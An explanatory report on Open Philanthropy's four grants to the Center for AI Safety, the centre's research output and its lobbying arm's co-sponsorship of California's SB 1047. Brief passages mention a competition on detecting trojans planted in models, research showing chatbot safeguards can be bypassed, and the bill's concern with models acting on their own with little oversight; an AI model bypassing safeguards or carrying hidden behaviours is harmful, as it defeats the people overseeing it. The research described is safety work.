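# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety and the SB 1047 disputes

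## How much did Open Philanthropy give the Center for AI Safety, and for what?

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended four grants totaling $12,485,288 to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) between November 2022 and October 2023. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence and helps other researchers do the same. In 2024 its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside group that formally backs a bill and helps its legislator develop and promote it. Opponents of the bill cited the grants as a reason to distrust CAIS.

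### The organisations

Open Philanthropy mostly investigates possible grants and recommends them to donors, above all Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. This is why its grant pages call grants "recommended" and the same grants appear in tax data under Good Ventures' name. Its programmes include farm animal welfare, global health, pandemics and "potential risks from advanced AI", which covers all four CAIS grants. Open Philanthropy is also the largest funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

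CAIS began in April 2022. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and was known in machine learning before he ran a nonprofit. CAIS's funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, credits him with the GELU function, a mathematical component of many language models, and with work on MMLU, a widely used test of what such models know. According to Intellispect, which republishes data from nonprofits' tax returns, CAIS had five employees at the end of 2022 and spent $816,760 that year. Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant was more than six times that amount.

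All four Open Philanthropy grants went to CAIS itself, not to its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047. CAIS is a 501(c)(3) charity, as its *Help us mitigate AI risks* states. Donors can therefore deduct their gifts from taxable income, but CAIS may lobby only within limits. The Action Fund is a separate organisation dating from July 2023. Intellispect lists it as a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for civic leagues and social welfare groups, which may make lobbying their main work.

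### The four grants

| Award date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | A philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant: general support, for about one year of operations |
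| **Total** | **$12,485,288** | |

The recipient of a general support grant may spend it on any of its charitable work. About 89% of the total was general support, so the published purposes give little detail about how the money was spent. The descriptions are also short. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, for example, is three sentences long.

Open Philanthropy named specific projects only for the February 2023 grant. Most of that money was for a fellowship for philosophers working on AI safety. The rest went to prizes at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference, and to a workshop on adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. NeurIPS had already taken place when Open Philanthropy made the award, so the award dates only loosely indicate when CAIS did the work.

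In November 2022 Open Philanthropy described CAIS as doing "technical research and field-building". Field-building means bringing people into a research area through courses, fellowships, prizes and other means. By April 2023 Open Philanthropy described the work as "research, field-building, and advocacy", and it used the same phrase in October. So Open Philanthropy knew ten months before SB 1047 was introduced that it was giving unrestricted money to an organisation that did advocacy.

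It would be a stretch to read "advocacy" as lobbying, which is narrower and in US tax law means trying to influence particular legislation. In its appeal to donors, CAIS uses "advocacy" for its efforts to "advise governmental bodies and promote AI safety more broadly". The grant descriptions don't mention a bill, California or the Action Fund.

They do not mention the compute cluster either. CAIS lends this pool of processors free of charge to outside AI safety researchers, and it is probably the best-known service CAIS offers them. CAIS says the cluster has 256 A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, but does not say who paid for it. The money could have come from Open Philanthropy's general support or from other donors. CAIS now accepts new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive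 Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. This suggests that CAIS has some arrangement with Schmidt Sciences today, but it does not show who originally paid for the cluster.

The October 2023 award was an exit grant, a last grant that gives a recipient time to replace a funder that is leaving. Open Philanthropy expected it to provide "approximately one year of operational support". Good Ventures repeated the description in *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. None of the three organizations, including CAIS, is known to have publicly explained why Open Philanthropy was leaving.

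The exit grant was too small to run all of CAIS for a year. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another compilation of nonprofit data, puts CAIS's 2024 operating budget at about $7.2 million, roughly four times the grant. Either "operational support" meant paying only part of CAIS's costs, or CAIS spent far more than Open Philanthropy had expected.

Both sides of the later argument can cite the timing. Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding CAIS about four months before SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024. But a year of support from the date of the award would have lasted until about October 2024, so CAIS would have been drawing on it the whole time the legislature was considering the bill.

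### What share of CAIS's income it was

US charities report their large donors to the IRS but can keep the names from the public. An outsider therefore has to add up the grants that foundations report. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles funders' tax filings, lists two payments from the Good Ventures Foundation in 2023, of $5,160,000 and $4,025,729. Both amounts exactly match Open Philanthropy's general support grants.

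The larger payment was for a grant that Open Philanthropy dates to November 2022. Such gaps are common because Open Philanthropy dates a grant by its award, a foundation reports it in the year of payment, and a charity counts it as revenue when the cash arrives or when the promise becomes firm. According to Intellispect, CAIS reported no pledges or grants receivable at the end of 2022, so it had evidently not yet recorded the November award.

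Grantable does not show the February 2023 grant as a payment from Good Ventures, although Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists it among the foundation's own grants. A likely route is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for other donors and reported giving CAIS $1,455,200 in 2023. That figure is within $200 of the February grant plus a $22,000 grant that another donor, Jaan Tallinn, made through the same foundation. This is an inference from matching sums, and no filing confirms it.

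Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS) — Total Funding Raised* puts Good Ventures' 2024 contribution at about $1.9 million, which fits the exit grant. It also gives CAIS's revenue as $16.1 million in 2023 and $10.2 million in 2024. The shares below use these revenue figures and Intellispect's figure for 2022.

| Year | CAIS revenue | Money from Good Ventures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.7 million | None that can be traced | About 0% |
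| 2023 | $16.1 million | $9.2 million, or $10.6 million with the February grant | 57% or 66% |
| 2024 | $10.2 million | About $1.9 million | About 18% |
| All three years | $33.0 million | $12.5 million | 38% |

The three-year figure of 38% is correct, but the share varied widely by year. Open Philanthropy provided well over half of CAIS's income in 2023 and less than a fifth in 2024, the year of the bill. These are shares of revenue, and a charity that takes in $16.1 million in one year may spend it in the next. CAIS's 2024 revenue was about $3 million more than the budget that Impala reports. Some of the 2023 money was probably still unspent while the Action Fund was campaigning for SB 1047.

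### The other donors

CAIS's first big donor was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then one of the most prominent donors in effective altruism. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), the bankrupt company told a Delaware court that it had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS during 2022. If CAIS booked the transfers as income, FTX supplied nearly 98% of its total revenue that year, which was $6,660,060.

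CAIS had spent little of this money when FTX failed. It ended 2022 with $5.9 million in cash, much of which the bankruptcy estate might try to recover. On 25 October 2023, the estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain details of the payments and any contracts behind them. No evidence connects this request to Open Philanthropy's exit grant, which came the same month. It is unclear whether the court granted the request or whether CAIS returned any of the money.

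Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, has given smaller sums over a longer period. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the review of applications and publishes the results. Its list shows these grants from Tallinn to CAIS:

- 2023: $22,000 and $909,000
- 2024: $1,000,000, $1,146,000, and $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls technology exports
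- 2025: $289,000
- 2026: $135,000, plus up to $357,000 to match gifts from other donors

The 2024 grants total $2,446,000, more than Open Philanthropy's exit grant. Tallinn also gave to the Action Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists those grants separately.

Twelve evaluators helped Tallinn choose the amounts by estimating the value of giving more money to each applicant, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the results at the end. CAIS had already received an advance of $433,911 in that round, so the $289,000 on the list understates what it got.

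Some of Tallinn's money appears in tax data under other names, which makes it easy to count twice. For example, Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* lists a $909,000 grant from Founders Pledge, a charity that passes on donors' gifts. The larger of Tallinn's 2023 grants was for the same amount and is almost certainly the same money.

FTX, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, all of whom had ties to effective altruism, together gave about $22 million of the $33 million that CAIS took in from 2022 to 2024, or roughly two-thirds. This assumes that Tallinn's 2023 and 2024 grants arrived within that period. The combined share matters more than Open Philanthropy's 38% to a critic worried about one movement's influence.

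The sources of the remaining third are only partly known. Grantable's list for 2024 includes $360,869 from Georgetown University and $333,333 from OpenAI, one of the companies that SB 1047 would have regulated, for "Research to ensure AI Safety". The grants it traces for 2023 and 2024 total $13.0 million, about half of CAIS's revenue in those years. Some of the other half came from the exit grant, which Grantable does not list, and much of the rest presumably came from donors who have not been publicly identified. Those donors could make CAIS's funding more or less concentrated than it looks.

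There is no confirmed Open Philanthropy grant to CAIS after October 2023. In August 2025, Open Philanthropy's page for the 2022 grant linked to the other three grants and to no later ones. Impala lists Good Ventures among CAIS's funders in 2025 but gives no amount, and the entry may be the exit grant recorded under a later filing year. In 2026, Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. They split the cost of dozens of them, but Tallinn alone funded the grant to CAIS.

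## What did the Center for AI Safety produce while it had the grants?

Between late 2022 and the end of 2024, CAIS lent processors to about 350 researchers, hosted a dozen philosophers on a fellowship and published several widely used AI benchmarks. It also organised a statement on human extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Open Philanthropy earmarked money only for the philosophy fellowship, a workshop and some prizes, so it is unknown how much of the other work it funded.

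### The fellowship, prizes and courses

In 2023 the philosophers spent seven months working on concepts that AI safety researchers use but rarely define carefully. One was corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Guest speakers included the philosophers Peter Railton and Hilary Greaves and two researchers from the AI company DeepMind.

In its year-end review, the Center for AI Safety (2023) counted 21 papers from the fellows. Its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* gives an earlier count of eighteen. The news list there includes four journal articles and nine drafts, so many of the 21 had probably not passed peer review when CAIS counted them. Not all of the papers raised alarm about AI. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, for example, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued that one way of building AI systems is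 safer than others.

The $1,433,000 grant contributed at most about $68,000 to each of the 21 papers, since Open Philanthropy also meant it to cover the workshop and prizes. The full cost per paper could be higher if CAIS also spent general support money on the fellowship. The fellows also started three workshops and a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*, which drew more than 30 submissions.

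CAIS also ran competitions and courses that Open Philanthropy did not mention in its grant descriptions. In 2023 it helped run a NeurIPS competition on detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. More than 125 teams entered. In December 2024 it published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and 240 people took the accompanying online course. Its 2024 SafeBench competition, supported by Schmidt Sciences, offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks.

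### The compute cluster

CAIS launched the cluster in February 2023, three months after Open Philanthropy's first general support grant. The grant could have helped fund the cluster, but CAIS also held several million dollars from FTX then.

Outside researchers apply to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) for an account on its computing cluster, then log in remotely. According to the CAIS user guide, they send each job from the login machine to a scheduler, a program that assigns it to free processors elsewhere in the cluster. Demand evidently exceeded supply, since CAIS told applicants in *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* that capacity was limited and that the form was mainly for professors.

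By November 2023, about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers. At the end of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (2024) counted about 350 researchers, 109 papers and more than 4,000 citations. So about 70% of the papers came in 2024, when Open Philanthropy provided less than a fifth of CAIS's income.

The totals overstate the help that outsiders received, because CAIS's own staff also used the cluster. CAIS's list of supported papers includes the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which CAIS researchers helped write. The list also includes papers on detecting Android malware and finding software flaws, which belong more to computer security than to AI safety.

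Some of this research would have happened anyway. CAIS surveyed its users, and 70% of the labs that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster. The other 30% said it had significantly sped up their work. But CAIS gives no response rate, and the labs were getting free use of processors from the organisation surveying them. Labs in the 70% might also have done smaller versions of their projects without the cluster.

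### A test of dangerous knowledge

In March 2024 CAIS, the data company Scale AI and a large group of academics and consultants released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. AI companies were already testing their models for knowledge that could help an attacker, but they kept the tests private, so outside researchers had no common measure. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of developing the questions at more than $200,000.

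A public test of weapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon, so Li and colleagues asked about topics close to the dangerous knowledge, such as an earlier step or a single component. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and two more screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The paper describes 4,157 questions, while CAIS's 2024 review gives 3,668, so CAIS evidently removed some later.

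A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot answer the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine the steps.

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the knowledge from trained models, which researchers call unlearning. Their method, CUT, works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They first gave a frozen copy of the model two prompts, one describing it as a novice in a hazardous topic and the other as an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gave a direction that stands for not knowing the topic. They then retrained the model to minimise this quantity:

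loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the squared distance, on hazardous text, between the retrained model's activations and the frozen copy's activations shifted in the novice direction. The retain loss is the squared distance between the two models' activations on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no shift. The number α sets how strongly the training protects general knowledge.

Li and colleagues did this for biology and cybersecurity but not for chemistry, where they were unsure that the benefit outweighed the damage to general ability. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions.

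| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The averages hide some of the cost. Zephyr-7B also lost much of its introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

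The questions seem to be a reasonable proxy. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and both models scored about the same on those as on the public set, before and after unlearning. The evidence that the knowledge was permanently removed is weaker. An automated attack failed to recover it from Yi-34B, but they tried this with only one question from each subject.

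### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The CAIS paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, July 2024) examines which "safety" tests larger models do better on simply because they are more capable. A company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score on such a test as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation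 of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
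| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped create. They also criticised scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which they described as popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper shows that CAIS was willing to criticise work that effective altruists favoured. But it came out nine months after the exit grant, so it is weak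 evidence of how freely CAIS would have spoken while it still hoped for more funding from Open Philanthropy.

The method has limits. The models ranged from very small to fairly large, and a test that correlates with capability across that range might still distinguish between two models of similar ability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

*Safetywashing* also seems too generous to WMDP. It argues that developers cannot misuse the benchmark for safetywashing because more capable models do worse on it. That is true, but the correlation of −87.5% is about as strong as the one for ETHICS, in the opposite direction. An unaltered model's WMDP score therefore adds little to what we can already infer from its general ability. The benchmark is most useful for comparing a model before and after someone has tried to remove hazardous knowledge from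 it.

CAIS researchers worked on several other well-known papers in these years. *Representation Engineering* described ways to make a model more or less honest by changing its activations. *DecodingTrust* broadly assessed the trustworthiness of GPT models and won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023. Other work showed that the safeguards on leading chatbots were easier to bypass than their developers had hoped.

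### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023, CAIS published its best-known product, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS now counts more than 700 signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

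The New York Times put the statement on its front page, and the President of the European Commission quoted it in full in her State of the Union address. In its 2023 review, CAIS said the statement had made extinction risk an acceptable topic of public debate and had influenced leaders in the US and UK. The replies CAIS cites from those two countries are more cautious than this suggests. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". The White House press secretary spoke of the need to mitigate AI's risks but, in the words CAIS quotes, did not mention extinction.

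The statement came out the month after Open Philanthropy made its second general support grant, which was the first grant to include "advocacy" in its description. The statement probably cost far less than the cluster or the fellowship.

### What was the work worth?

CAIS's reviews list outputs but not costs. One reader commented on a copy of the Center for AI Safety (2023) review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asking for the year's total spending to judge cost-effectiveness.

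CAIS did publish a model of the value of some of its programmes, on 10 July 2023. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives this formula for each participant:

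QARYs = job weight × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral runs over 60 years. The job weight is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

One of the programmes in the model is ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), a summer course that CAIS ran for undergraduates. Its budget was $330,000. The estimate changes a great deal as the model takes in more factors:

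| Factors included so far | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 64 | 190 |
| Careers the students are likely to have | 90 | 270 |
| Ability and relevance of their research | 340 | 1,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 6.4 | 19 |

The last step cuts the estimate by a factor of about 50, mostly because of the time discount. The model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work does more to shape a young field. At that rate, a 58-year career that starts two years from now is worth about three years of research today.

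*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates that MLSS produces 19 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 170 for paying a talented scientist for a year. The model assumes that this scientist has ten times the average ability. With average ability, the scientist's figure would be about 17, so the ranking depends on this assumption. One reader searched the published code for the tenfold figure and could not find it.

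CAIS warned that most of the inputs were first guesses, made after little thought and then adjusted for consistency. It had already replaced MLSS with another course, and it deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering estimate of its own programme. But the model covers only technical research, so it leaves out the Statement and would assign little or no value to the philosophers' work.

Most outside assessments cover single pieces of work. Conference reviewers accepted WMDP and *Safetywashing*, and CAIS says the US and UK AI Safety Institutes used its HarmBench test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. These suggest the research was good, but they do not show whether the work as a whole was worth $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy's description of the exit grant does not assess the work either.

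### How the work has fared since

Researchers still use WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new unlearning method on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, using Zephyr-7B and other models.

CAIS's two most prominent later benchmarks, both made with Scale AI, measure capability rather than safety. CAIS began collecting questions for the first in 2024, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the benchmark the following January. The exam has 2,500 very hard questions across academic fields, including one that asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The journal *Nature* published a study of the exam a year after its release. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), the top model scored about 38% in February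 2026.

Some of the exam's official answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature and found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* links this to the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. Scale AI's own check later found an error rate of 18%. At these error rates, a model that answered every question in these subjects correctly would score only about 70% to 80%.

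Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues published the second benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, in October 2025, two years after the exit grant. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

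## How did the Center for AI Safety come to co-sponsor SB 1047?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, approached CAIS about AI legislation in 2023. CAIS set up the CAIS Action Fund partly in response, and the Action Fund became one of three co-sponsors of SB 1047, which Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

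### Why CAIS formed a lobbying arm

Wiener was best known for bills to make housing easier to build. In 2023 he went to a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the New York Times reported that he got the idea for the bill there. The blog's author supported the bill and relied mostly on anonymous sources who also supported it.

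CAIS formed the Action Fund in July 2023. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, discussed the decision in May 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode about SB 1047. He said that policymakers, including Wiener, had been sending CAIS many inquiries, and that CAIS wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work" than a 501(c)(3) can. In September 2023, Wiener introduced SB 294, an intent bill, which announces a legislator's plans without containing the detailed rules.

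Calvin later gave Pirate Wires, an online publication critical of the bill, a slightly different order of events, saying that CAIS created the Action Fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Taken literally, this means Wiener was looking for co-sponsors before July 2023, at least two months before his intent bill. Pirate Wires concluded instead that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor. That sequence fits the dates better and matches what Calvin had said on the podcast. In both versions, CAIS had a lobbying arm and knew of Wiener's interest about three months before Open Philanthropy made its exit grant.

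### The Action Fund's size and donors

The Action Fund was small in 2023 and grew quickly in 2024, the year of the bill, according to tax return data republished by Siviq.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Net assets at year end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |

In 2024 the Action Fund had four employees and spent most of its money on outside help, including $501,237 on lobbyists and $476,914 on lawyers. Hendrycks worked about five hours a week as its unpaid president. The Action Fund also works on federal policy, so the $2.4 million is an upper limit on what it spent on SB 1047 that year.

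The public copy of the tax return omits donors' names. Jaan Tallinn is one known donor, but sources disagree about whether his $1 million grant in 2024 went to the Action Fund or to CAIS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own list puts it under CAIS, and that list is better evidence than a second-hand account. If the money went to the Action Fund, it made up about 28% of the contributions the Action Fund received that year, and Tallinn's 2024 gifts to CAIS would total $1,446,000, which is less than the exit grant.

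### The other co-sponsors

Encode Justice is a youth organisation that campaigns on AI. Sneha Revanur founded it with other teenagers, and Astral Codex Ten says it grew within four years to about a thousand young people around the world. Late in the campaign it recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill.

Economic Security California Action is a progressive group more concerned with who benefits from AI than with catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten credits it with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford to train large models. When Wiener introduced the bill, the group's director, Teri Olle, praised CalCompute and criticised the dominance of a few companies, but did not mention catastrophic risk (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of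 Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*).

### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered new versions of such models if a developer's fine-tuning (further training on new data) cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Wiener's office said in February 2024 that no existing system was as powerful as a model at the 10^26 threshold would be.

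The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included equally severe harm from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The bill did not hold developers responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

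Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- be able to shut down training and every copy under its control
- write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown
- publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the Attorney General on request

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

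From 2026, developers would have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. The bill would also have required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance each year. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

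The whistleblower rules protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a violation to the state. They also protected people who reported a dangerous model that was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

The Attorney General could sue developers who broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The limit rose to 30% for later violations.

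The CalCompute section was much less definite. It set up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, which would be housed within the University of California if possible, and even the planning depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

### What the amendments removed

Legislators amended the bill ten times. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version of 20 March, which was considerably stricter.

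| Subject | March 2024 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Before training | Certify under penalty of perjury that the model would lack hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Adopt safeguards and a safety protocol |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
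| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Prices | Developers and cluster operators must publish uniform prices | No such rule |

The Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator within the state's technology department, would have reviewed developers' certificates, written safety standards, accredited outside inspectors and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The board that replaced it had the narrower job of approving regulations and guidance from an existing state agency.

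Some of the changes came from *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a June hearing. The committee's amendments put the Division under a board and removed an exemption for models that developers judged unlikely to be dangerous. They also required outside audits starting in 2028, which a later amendment changed to 2026.

Wiener made the largest concessions in August. He dropped the Division and the perjury penalty, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that this probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable in court.

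Brookings considered the limit on the Attorney General, which Anthropic had requested, the most significant change. It said the state could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. This overstates the limit, because the final text puts this kind of condition on fines but not on injunctions. The Attorney General could apparently still have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

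### Who wrote it?

Pirate Wires wrote in July 2024 that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, used the same phrase about CAIS and Hendrycks in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. But he refers readers to Pirate Wires for the details, so his essay adds little independent evidence.

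Pirate Wires based the charge mainly on Calvin's podcast interview, a detailed defence of the bill that Hendrycks posted soon after it was introduced, and his testimony to a legislative committee on 2 July. These show that CAIS knew the bill well and helped develop it, as one would expect of a co-sponsor, but not who drafted it.

Calvin said on the podcast that the co-sponsors gave technical advice and commented on the wording of amendments, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Calvin had an obvious reason to play down the Action Fund's role. His account also does not quite contradict the charge, since a senator can make the final decisions on a bill that someone else drafted.

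Other supporters gave the co-sponsors more credit. Astral Codex Ten says many of the bill's specifics came from them, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, introduced Calvin to its podcast listeners as someone who "helped shape" it. In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, which suggests that his staff did not write it alone.

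There is also good evidence that CAIS did not control the bill's contents. CalCompute apparently came from another co-sponsor, an Assembly committee rewrote parts of the bill, and Anthropic obtained a change that weakened enforcement. Ball himself writes in his essay that earlier in 2024 CAIS had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. CAIS may have settled for the higher figure to help the bill pass, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply wrote the law it wanted.

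CAIS and the Action Fund probably drafted, or closely guided, much of the original safety section, but "in all but name" is a poor description of the final bill. Early drafts or letters between the Action Fund and Wiener's office could show how the two divided the work, but neither side has cited any.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. These totals come from the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Some early reports differ, such as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), which gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, probably because members were still adding their votes.

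By then, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic had come to favor it after the August amendments.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost and not by the risks of how people used them. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He did not mention CAIS or its donors.

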